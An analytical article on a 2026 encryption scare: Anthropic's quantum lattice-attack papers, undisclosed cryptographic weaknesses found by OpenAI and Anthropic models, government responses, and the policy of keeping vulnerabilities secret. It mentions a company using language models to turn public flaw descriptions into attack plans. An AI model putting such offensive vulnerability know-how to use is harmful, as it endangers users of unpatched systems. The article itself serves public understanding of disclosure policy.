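On 16 November Anthropic privately sent its lattice findings to several cryptographers, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Other researchers heard about them after a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that month. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI labs were almost certainly sitting on cryptographic "bombshells". Two days later he described a coming breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use, but speculation was already spreading.

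The scare grew on Sunday 29 November, when an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the website of a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Weis then said the panel was independent of Anthropic and the post was not an announcement. Hours later, an organiser of the MIT workshop renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", which made people more suspicious, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

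The most alarming rumour was that a lab had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys, though no lab had claimed to have done so. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard the rumour "from a few people", and Germany's cyber agency looked into it.

That Sunday, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency founder who said he knew of Anthropic's paper from a briefing, posted a hash of its title. Someone had worked out the title by early Monday, according to a timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* by the blogger thezvi. A short title is much easier to recover from its hash than the long descriptions behind the hashes in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, because anyone can guess likely wordings and check whether one produces the same hash.

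### The lattice papers of 30 November

Anthropic published four papers on Monday evening. The main one describes how a quantum computer could solve some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. As keys get longer, the work needed grows at a quasi-polynomial rate, much more slowly than with earlier methods.

An attack whose number of steps grows slowly with key size can still be useless at the key sizes people use. In an invented example, an old attack on a key of size *n* takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). For a key of size 1,024, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^1,000, so the new one is far slower. For a key of size 16,384, the old attack takes 2^4,096 steps and the new one takes 2^2,744, so the new one is faster, but neither is remotely feasible.

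By two published accounts, the attack is out of reach against the real standards. In a comment quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer on the review panel, wrote that even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall well short of what the attack needs. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) instead applies the figure to the machine's quantum bits, and notes that such a machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

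Anthropic had shown its drafts to several of the panel's 21 cryptographers, and Lyubashevsky's employer developed the algorithms behind both standards, so the panel was not entirely independent. But Anthropic published the papers in full, which lets others check the panel's conclusion. Cloudflare's researchers and Britain's cyber agency also judged the attack impractical.

The panel considered it "reasonable to expect that the attack will be improved in the near future", though the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel thought a real threat would take many more breakthroughs, according to The Standard's *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose regular pattern makes encryption more efficient but may give an attacker something to exploit. The other three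 papers raised the company's confidence in lattices without that pattern, which are slower to use.

The panel advised organisations to continue adopting the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. It recommended hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both, and systems that can switch methods quickly. It also asked AI labs to tell cryptographers which systems their models had failed to break, and how much effort had gone into the attempts.

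When Anthropic released the papers, it said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. This was true of the papers, but Anthropic had almost certainly already found the other weaknesses, which the government announced two days later. Readers who took the company's statement to mean that encryption in general was safe had no way of knowing this.

### Two American statements on one day

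On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA published its own warning and signed a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Both documents mentioned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use, but their assessments of the danger sounded very different.

| | NSA alone | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office |
|---|---|---|
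| Main audience | Owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems | Industry, critical infrastructure and the public |
| Assessment | A "significant threat" from the discoveries and quantum computing together | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| Main concern | Stored secrets and equipment that will stay in use for years | Present danger, and the spread of AI abilities to criminals and adversaries |
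| Request | "Immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography | Upgrade quickly, with help from government and industry |

The NSA signed both statements, so a simple disagreement with the rest of the government is unlikely, although ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reported one. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told the magazine that the two were "answering different questions". He thought the joint statement was about what attackers can do now, while the NSA was thinking about spies who store data to decrypt later.

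The audiences support this reading. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that national security systems handle intelligence, military command and weapons, or hold classified information. Some of their secrets must be kept for decades, whereas a streaming service faces far less danger if someone decrypts today's traffic in ten years. Some of their equipment also checks that new software is genuine, using a signature method that is built into the hardware and that no update can change. If attackers learn to forge those signatures in 2035, a device bought in 2027 may still be in service, and its owner may have to replace it.

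In the joint wording, officials ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. Their wording would still be accurate if a few governments could already use an expensive attack, or if a cheap attack were several years away. Both statements can therefore be true. But readers could not tell which of these situations they were in, because officials did not disclose what the labs had found.

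*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, in accompanying guidance, told operators to remove several methods that are common in websites, signed software and cryptocurrencies. The agency did not say that anyone had weakened these methods, and it does not approve them for national security systems anyway. As a stopgap, it suggested larger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. This suggests that the NSA did not think RSA was about to fail completely, but the advice may simply repeat existing policy, since the NSA's fallback list for systems that cannot yet upgrade comes from an older set of approved methods.

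Some of the urgency also predates the discoveries. The NSA had announced post-quantum measures on 1 October under an executive order that Trump signed in June. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. Suppliers would therefore have needed a reminder in December even without the discoveries.

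The guidance was clearer about lattice-based methods. iTnews' *NSA say get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA still requires two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, at their highest settings. The NSA also recommends upgrading servers to version 1.3 of TLS, the system that encrypts web connections, as a quick first step. The hybrid methods it recommends work only with that version, and many servers can switch with a change of settings.

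The day after the warnings, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones, but gave no dates.

### What the companies endorsed, and who had been briefed

Late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a joint statement. They said they "strongly support" the US guidance on moving to NIST's post-quantum standards and promised to help organisations and governments make the change, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). Biometric Update also lists Meta among the signatories. The companies urged everyone to move "as soon as possible" but did not describe the discoveries. The statement shows that they agreed on the remedy, but it doesn't establish that all of them knew what the weaknesses were.

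La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as writing, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that Cloudflare could not yet give all the details. When someone asked what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography."

Prince's remark is the most specific public one by someone with inside knowledge, and it covers most of the public-key encryption that organisations need to replace. But telling people to assume something is a way to get them to prepare, and Prince did not say that either method was broken. He may have named both to avoid revealing which one mattered. He also has a commercial interest in the switch, because Cloudflare has offered post-quantum encryption since 2022, although that doesn't explain why he would invent a briefing.

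Once warned, Cloudflare can protect many others, as Microsoft can through Windows. When Cloudflare upgrades its servers, it strengthens the connections between them and visitors to its customers' websites.

Only a few recipients of the secret details are publicly known. The labs reported the weaknesses to the US government, which told Britain. Cloudflare's CEO, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had received a briefing, but it is not publicly known how much other companies, apart from the two labs, learned. The cryptographers who received Anthropic's drafts in November reviewed the lattice results, which are separate from these weaknesses.

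Hours before Anthropic published the lattice papers, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson requested a classified briefing from the labs and several agencies on whether AI could break encryption. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that they also wanted to know what resources agencies needed to protect federal networks.

### Britain separates the two findings

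The American statements did not make clear whether the discoveries were the ones Anthropic had just published. The phrase "currently in use" could also describe ML-KEM, which many websites already use. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery concerned "other algorithms" in use and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. He also said it was new and valid.

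The NCSC learned of the new encryption threat from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He referred to the NSA questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret.

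He was more willing to discuss the danger. He said there was "no immediate threat", a broader reassurance than the American one, and that people did not need to worry about their bank accounts. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". This suggests that an attack would take resources that only governments have, though he may also have been relying on the method staying secret.

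Whitehouse added that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. That helps explain why he was calm about ordinary users, whose browsers and phones update automatically. The figure probably covers the encryption of web traffic but not signatures, which websites started to upgrade later. It is also a poor guide to old internal networks in large organisations, where Whitehouse expected most of the work to be. He compared the job to preparing computers for the year 2000, which required programmers to check huge amounts of software.

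The British account was far more useful than the American one, and it revealed nothing that would obviously help an attacker. Whitehouse explained in only a few sentences that the two findings had different causes and called for different responses. American officials could probably have said the same the day before.

### Confusion and share prices

Before Anthropic released the papers, the investor Nic Carter predicted that organisations would abandon lattice signatures. Within a few days, he called the NSA's warning "a repudiation" of that kind of reaction, because the agency still recommended lattices. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that he saw two possible explanations for the warning. Either a lab had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack RSA or elliptic curves, or the NSA was worried about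 the lattice result.

Security specialists and the security press were unsure too. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* presented the lattice research as an example of the advances the NSA had in mind. In the same article, an executive at the security company Zero Networks guessed that the false RSA rumour had prompted the warning. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) concluded from the lattice papers that there was "plenty of time" to continue the migration. That was a fair reading of the papers, but they could not show how urgent the secret discoveries were.

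Reassurances could mislead in the same way. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said Anthropic's research posed no immediate threat to Bitcoin or Ethereum. Bitcoin signs transactions with elliptic curves, so an attack on lattices does not affect it. But the unpublished weaknesses might affect Bitcoin if they involve elliptic curves, as Prince's advice suggests. Investors who remembered only Monday's reassurance could have missed this risk.

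Anthropic received much of the blame. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had an advance copy of the lattice research, asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". Before the release, he had publicly said that major cryptocurrencies were safe, to reduce economic uncertainty, and he objected that this should not have been left to "random folks", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Anthropic could have stopped the worst rumour a day earlier, without revealing the secret weaknesses, by publishing a short notice on Sunday that its coming papers did not affect RSA.

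Anthropic's own shares showed the clearest recorded market movement, rising 15% amid the rumours, according to Metz. Some buyers may have thought that a model able to break RSA would be very valuable, though nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the rumours. The company had only recently sold shares to the public, so Regulation FD now applies to it, though it did not during the spring briefings. A leak can change the company's value by billions of dollars.

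### Which deadlines moved

For all the urgent language, governments did not immediately change their main dates.

| | Target before the warnings | Position on 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies' most important systems | New key exchange by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031 | Same dates |
| US agencies' remaining systems | 2035 | Same date, with a faster NIST timetable for retiring old methods to come |
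| US national security systems | Quantum-resistant purchases from 1 January 2027 | Same date, with an NSA call to speed up now |
| British organisations | Plans by 2028, top priorities by 2031, everything by 2035 | Same dates |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |

The American target date for key exchange is a year earlier than the one for signatures. This makes sense because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later, whereas a forged signature is useful only while people still trust the old method.

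CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Whitehouse called the British timetable "sufficient in order to manage the risk effectively", but said organisations that could move faster should. He also insisted that the dates "aren't optional". The opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, said 2031 was too late. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports that she accused the government of being "quite sleepy".

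Whitehouse knew about the discovery and Badenoch presumably did not, which is a reason to give Whitehouse's judgement more weight. Yet the labs know even more, and they chose 2027. This need not mean that they expect a disaster in 2028. They run mostly modern systems and have plenty of engineers, so they can move faster than a health service, which may have thousands of old devices. They also hold unreleased models and the secret attack methods, which foreign spies would like to steal. Still, moving an expensive project forward by several years is stronger evidence of concern than signing a statement.

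According to thezvi's timeline, Google and Mozilla also announced on 3 December that they planned to stop using P-256, one of the most common elliptic curves. The announcement fits Prince's remark, but it does not show that P-256 is weak, because the companies could have made the same decision based on the public warnings alone.

### The labs' statement of 5 December

On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on OpenAI's website that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. These were the discoveries officials had mentioned on 2 December, and they were unrelated to the lattice papers.

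The labs said the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". A programming mistake usually affects one product, whose maker can patch it, but a mathematical weakness affects every product that uses the method, however carefully the product was programmed. Because the weaknesses have always existed, someone else may have found them first. The two labs found the weaknesses independently, as Calif and OpenAI did with the PHP flaw in August, so a third team with a similar model could too.

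In a statement, the companies repeated that the findings were not "an immediate threat to the public" and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Axios saw the statement as an attempt to calm fears and coordinate the message, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. Three days after the first warning, the statement also publicly confirmed who had made the discoveries.

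The labs said openly that they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also left out:

- which encryption methods have the weaknesses
- whether an attack needs a quantum computer
- how much time and money an attack would take
- whether both labs found the same weakness
- which companies and governments, apart from the United States, know the details
- whether independent cryptographers have checked the results.

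In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) points out that neither the labs nor the government had said whether the weaknesses break any method completely or only undermine some of the assumptions behind it. The difference affects how soon organisations need to act. If an attack makes RSA a thousand times easier to break but still needs millions of years, they can follow the existing timetable. But if a government with a large data centre could decrypt one important message in a month, they should already be moving their most sensitive data.

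Whether the attack needs a quantum computer matters almost as much. If it does, nobody can use it yet, though the discovery may bring forward the date when quantum computers become dangerous. If ordinary computers are enough, attackers don't have to wait for a better machine, so protecting people depends more on keeping the method secret.

Organisations can act without these answers, because the advice in every case is to find the old encryption methods and replace them, starting with those protecting the data that must stay secret longest. But a hospital with a limited budget also has to decide whether to replace its encryption before fixing its other security problems, and the statement is little help with that choice.

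## Who decides whether a weakness stays secret, and for how long?

OpenAI and Anthropic reported the weaknesses they had found in current encryption to the US government, whose National Security Agency (NSA) both protects computer systems and breaks into them. The NSA's defenders want to replace a weak encryption method as soon as they can, but its spies may prefer to keep the weakness secret and read the messages of anyone who still uses the method. The same conflict arises over an ordinary flaw in Windows or PHP, because once the maintainer writes a patch, the NSA gradually loses a way into computers that run the software.

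The United States settles this conflict through the vulnerabilities equities process, in which several agencies decide together whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. "Equities" here means the interests each agency has at stake. The process dates from 2010, but the White House did not publish a full account of its rules until November 2017, six months after hackers used a stolen NSA exploit in a worldwide attack.

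### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The exploit, EternalBlue, used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. It let an attacker run code on a machine over a network without a password. According to former officials, the NSA used it to gather valuable intelligence for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency reportedly then warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the group published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. On 12 May hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

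Most victims could have installed the patch in the 59 days before the attack, but many organisations take longer than that to install patches. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it first found it, most of those computers would have had the patch for years. The agency would also have lost five years of intelligence, and outsiders cannot judge how valuable that intelligence was.

Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described the new rules as a response to calls for transparency after the Shadow Brokers' leaks.

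### The 2017 charter

Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, usually known as the charter, the government should tell a product's maker about a flaw unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a popular firewall. The agency describes the flaw to the process's secretariat and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat alerts the other agencies, which have five business days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and can decide by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the maker within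 seven business days. If the board decides to keep it secret, it has to reconsider every year.

The board's members come from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the CIA, the White House budget office, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA has a seat through the Defense Department and also runs the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. The NSA has the most to lose from disclosure, but other members can outvote it.

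| Interest | What the board weighs |
|---|---|
| Defence | How widely people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch |
| Intelligence and law enforcement | What the flaw is worth, whether another method would do the same job, and whether disclosure would expose an operation |
| Business | How companies would react if they learned that the government had known |
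| Foreign relations | How allies and other countries would react |

Short of full disclosure, the board can also limit how agencies use a flaw, tell allied governments about it at a classified level, or tell some organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

The process has exceptions. An agreement with a foreign government or a private company, such as a contract with a firm that sells exploits, can prevent the government from disclosing a flaw. The process also does not cover flaws that security researchers or incident responders already plan to disclose quickly.

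Little information about the board's decisions is public. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but not how long it had used them first or how serious the other 9% were. According to a later intelligence report to Congress, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. It had earlier decided to keep ten of them secret, so the yearly review does sometimes change the outcome. The report did not include the number of flaws the government still held.

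No law requires the government to favour disclosure. Andi Wilson of the research institute New America warned in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that "this is policy not law", and that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Senators had introduced a bill that May to write the process into law, but Congress never passed it.

### Would a lab's report go through the process?

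Most flaws that AI labs find would not enter the government's process for deciding whether to disclose them. To enter, a flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known, according to Wiley's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. The charter counts a flaw as publicly known if its maker is aware of it, so when Anthropic reports a bug to FFmpeg's maintainers, the board has nothing to decide. A report that reaches CISA for coordinated disclosure would probably fall under the exception for flaws that someone already plans to disclose.

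If a lab tells the government about a new vulnerability first, the charter seems to apply, because it covers vulnerabilities the government "obtains knowledge of." But the same paragraph describes the charter's main purpose as disclosing vulnerabilities "discovered by" the government, and an agency that wanted to avoid the board could rely on that narrower wording. It might also point to a confidentiality agreement with the lab. Agencies that use a frontier model to find flaws themselves can't make either argument.

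The encryption weaknesses fit the rules even less well, because a mathematical method has no maker who can patch it. Officials have not disclosed whether the board considered them. The government told Britain through classified channels and, without identifying the weakness, told the public to replace old encryption. This closely resembles two of the charter's in-between options. The board may have chosen this approach, or officials may have chosen it on their own.

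The board's decisions apply only to the government. In 2017 the process dealt mainly with flaws that agencies had found or bought, so a flaw the board decided to keep secret usually stayed secret. A lab that finds a flaw can still tell the maker or publish it, unless it has agreed not to or a law forbids it. Neither the labs nor the companies and maintainers who would have to fix the flaws have a seat on the board.

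### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

The strongest argument for keeping a flaw secret is that nobody else is likely to find it. Secrecy does the public little harm if only the NSA knows about the flaw and nobody steals it, but if China has found it too, the NSA's silence leaves American computers open to attack. Two studies in 2017 estimated how likely it is that someone else will find the same flaw.

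| | RAND | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | More than 200 behind one private group's exploits, from 2002 to 2016 | More than 2,600 in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL |
| What counts as finding a flaw again | Someone outside the group finds it and makes it public | Two different parties report it |
| Main result | 5.76% in a year | 12.7% overall |
| Range | 0.87% in 90 days to 40% over 14 years | 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

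The first study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), is based on rare access to 14 years of records from a group that develops exploits, which the researchers called BUSBY. More than half of the group's exploits relied on flaws that were still unknown to the public. The researchers divided the 14 years into equal periods and calculated what share of the flaws the group used had been disclosed by outsiders by the end of each. They estimated that an exploit lasts an average of 6.9 years before the public learns of its flaw, though a quarter last less than about a year and a half.

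The security blogger hboeck objected that nobody could work out the true rate from these records without knowing every flaw that every other secret group held. The objection is right, and it means the true rate is probably higher than 5.76%. If Russian spies had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, Ablon and Bogart would have counted it as undiscovered, even though this is exactly the risk that the equities process is supposed to account for.

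Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how many flaws reported to software makers had a second, independent finder. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. The first version, in July 2017, gave rediscovery rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because Google's automated testing had labelled some reports as duplicates when only one party was involved. It also included an estimate that rediscovery of the NSA's secrets might explain up to a third of the previously unknown flaws found in attacks each year. The researchers removed the section behind this estimate when they corrected the data, so the estimate is not reliable.

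The two studies differ mostly because they looked at different people. Bounty hunters search the same few popular programs for flaws that will earn a reward, so they often find the same ones. Ablon and Bogart thought that private exploit developers look for different kinds of flaws and use different methods. The NSA probably has more in common with BUSBY than with the bounty hunters, so RAND's figure would be the better starting point for the agency's secrets, though that figure is a minimum.

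If someone else has a steady 5.76% chance each year of finding and disclosing a secret flaw, the chance of that happening within five years, about as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue, is roughly one in four. An agency with 50 secret flaws could expect others to find and disclose about three a year.

Ablon and Bogart saw two possible reasons for the low rediscovery rate, and either could justify secrecy. The flaws may be so hard to find that others will miss them, or software may contain so many flaws that fixing one barely helps because an attacker will find another. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concluded that if rediscovery is rare enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything the NSA holds. The NSA's 91% disclosure rate suggests that the agency has not reasoned this way, or that most of the flaws it finds are of little use to it.

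Newer research casts doubt on the idea that fixing one flaw barely helps. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) estimated how hard flaws are to find in Firefox and Chromium, the software behind Chrome, from how likely they are to be rediscovered. It concluded that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find others. The supply of easy-to-find flaws in those browsers therefore seems limited, and each repair reduces it.

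### What AI does to the odds

All these studies describe people searching by hand or with older tools. AI will probably raise the rate of rediscovery, partly because it makes searches more alike. If the NSA, a Chinese agency and a criminal gang all search the same code with similar models, the differences in method that kept BUSBY's flaws hidden mostly disappear.

Easier searching also makes two teams more likely to find the same flaw, even if their models work in completely different ways. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each team finds ten at random. The teams will usually have none in common, and the chance that the second team has found any particular flaw the first team found is 1%. If better models let each team find 500, that chance rises to 50%. A flaw that was safe to keep secret when searching was harder can therefore become dangerous to keep secret within a few months, even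 if nobody learns anything new about it.

The PHP flaw that Calif and OpenAI both reported was one of several discoveries that more than one team made in 2026. In July, two teams proved the same result about quantum encryption and posted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. Both teams had started from the same talk and used the same AI model. That month, Anthropic also published an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team had attacked HAWK with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, using a different mathematical approach.

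These cases show that separate teams sometimes find the same flaw, but not how often, because flaws that only one team found rarely get written about. The closest available figure is from the test of Anthropic's free scanner, where about 11% of the serious findings were already known or repeated. That is close to the Harvard rate, though it doesn't separate known flaws from repeats. Gold Eagle could produce a much better figure, since it already has to compare reports from many companies. It could publish the share of flaws that two or more companies reported independently, and it wouldn't have to identify any of the flaws.

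The encryption weaknesses are less convincing evidence of rediscovery than they seem, because the two labs may have found different ones. That would not be reassuring, though, because there would have been at least two weaknesses for a third team to find.

Encryption also differs from ordinary software because it has so few targets. Everyone who wants to read secret messages knows to attack RSA and elliptic curves. The argument that another flaw always exists doesn't apply to these methods, because replacing a weak one protects everything that depended on it.

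### The dispute over embargoes

Open-source maintainers make a smaller version of this decision every week. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote to a security mailing list that he was "sorely tempted" to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and stop keeping such flaws secret under embargo. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that other maintainers flooded with reports seemed to agree, and linked to pages from the Linux kernel and three widely used programs that translate web addresses.

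During an embargo, maintainers can't discuss the flaw in public, ask most of their colleagues for help or test a fix in the open. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argued that these restrictions can delay a patch, and that they may bring no benefit if an attacker finds the same flaw with the same tool. He suggested that several reports of one flaw could be a signal to drop the embargo and hurry.

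ROI AI (2026), a company posting from its sales address, called publishing vulnerability reports careless. It argued that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, while public ones put them under pressure and help attackers. It added that it gets good results by using language models to collect engineers' public descriptions of flaws and turn them into attack plans. Bachmeyer suspected he was arguing with a machine set up to advertise a product. The point about public descriptions is sound whoever wrote it, because a model can find a flaw much more easily when someone has already explained where it is.

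People disagree partly because they have different flaws in mind. Keeping a minor bug secret is mostly wasted effort if a cheap scan can find it, because attackers can find it too and have little reason to want it. A serious flaw may have taken a skilled researcher weeks to find with an unreleased model, and an embargo can then give users a real head start. Curl's policy roughly follows this distinction by keeping only serious flaws private. ROI AI also accepted that maintainers could work on a fix in public if they left out the sensitive details, though anyone who reads code well can often guess them.

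### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA apparently wanted to go further than keeping discoveries secret. On 3 December The New York Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly made the request some weeks earlier, before the rumours about RSA began. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. The NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about the request.

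Three days later, VandeHei (2026) reported in a fuller account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked the labs to pause, though it was unclear whether all of them did.

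Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The risk of theft is the best argument for a pause. The NSA could not keep its own EternalBlue exploit safe, and a lab may do no better. If the labs have found a weakness but not yet developed it into a working attack, stopping there leaves much less for a thief to take.

Unlike secrecy alone, a pause would also prevent the labs from learning how bad the weakness is, which methods to replace first, and how soon. A Chinese lab that continued its research could learn these things before American companies did.

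The labs' joint statement of 5 December doesn't mention the request. On OpenAI's website, they defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities as a way to learn what a model can do before release and give defenders time to act. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), AFP took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. The companies may still have accepted part of what the NSA wanted, since they have restricted access to the findings, and a small team could carry on the work.

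The public evidence is consistent with the NSA being mainly worried about defence, but it doesn't rule out that the agency wants the discoveries for itself. A small team that reports closely to the NSA would give it early knowledge of any new attack, while other countries' spies would know nothing about it. The NSA has also told everyone to replace the old encryption methods quickly, which would be odd if it hoped to exploit them for years. But it could still benefit from a secret attack, because replacing encryption takes years and doesn't protect messages the agency has already collected.

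### Goldwasser's case for continuing

The labs' statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She had made the argument a day earlier in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She welcomes closer coordination between labs, security agencies and researchers, and thinks discoveries about systems in use must be handled responsibly when people need time to prepare. But she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing the research that leads to it.

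Goldwasser's reason is that people trust an encryption method because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. With fewer attempts, the method would be just as weak, but people would be more confident in it. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a handful of labs. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she may gain from more investment in cryptography. But cryptographers with no company to promote have long held the same view.

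Her argument supports the labs' decision to keep testing more than it supports their handling of the results. The scrutiny she values comes from open research and independent review, and outsiders can't review weaknesses that the labs won't describe. The labs' new model safeguards are sensible protection against criminals, but they could also stop university cryptographers from doing the same legitimate research that the labs defend for themselves.

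The benefit of a pause depends on how far ahead the American labs are. AISI found open models a few months behind in cyber abilities. Nobody has shown that the same gap exists in cryptography, but if it does, a pause would delay the spread of these attacks by months, while many organisations' plans to replace old encryption run until 2035. The delay would help only if people used it to replace their encryption, and they are more likely to hurry if they know why they should.

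### Who bears the risk

Until the 1990s, people who found a flaw often told the maker and waited for a patch, however long it took. Some makers took so long that frustrated researchers set up mailing lists to publish flaws in full, as Ozment (2005) recounts. Fixed deadlines, such as Anthropic's 90 days and CERT/CC's 45, are a compromise between these approaches, and each of the three puts different people at risk.

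| Approach | Who is exposed | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Users who have no patch yet, especially those with few staff | Attackers probably know already, or nobody uses the product |
| Publish on a fixed date | Users of software whose maintainers miss the date | A maintainer can write a patch within weeks |
| Keep it secret indefinitely | Everyone who uses the product, if someone else finds or steals the flaw | Others are very unlikely to find it, and its holder can keep it safe |

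Users bear most of the risk in every case, but under indefinite secrecy they don't know it. A hospital that learns of an unpatched flaw can at least disconnect a machine. In 2016 an English hospital could not have protected itself from EternalBlue specifically, because it had never heard of it, while an American intelligence agency benefited from the secret. No health department sits on the Equities Review Board, though agencies with an interest in a particular flaw can take part.

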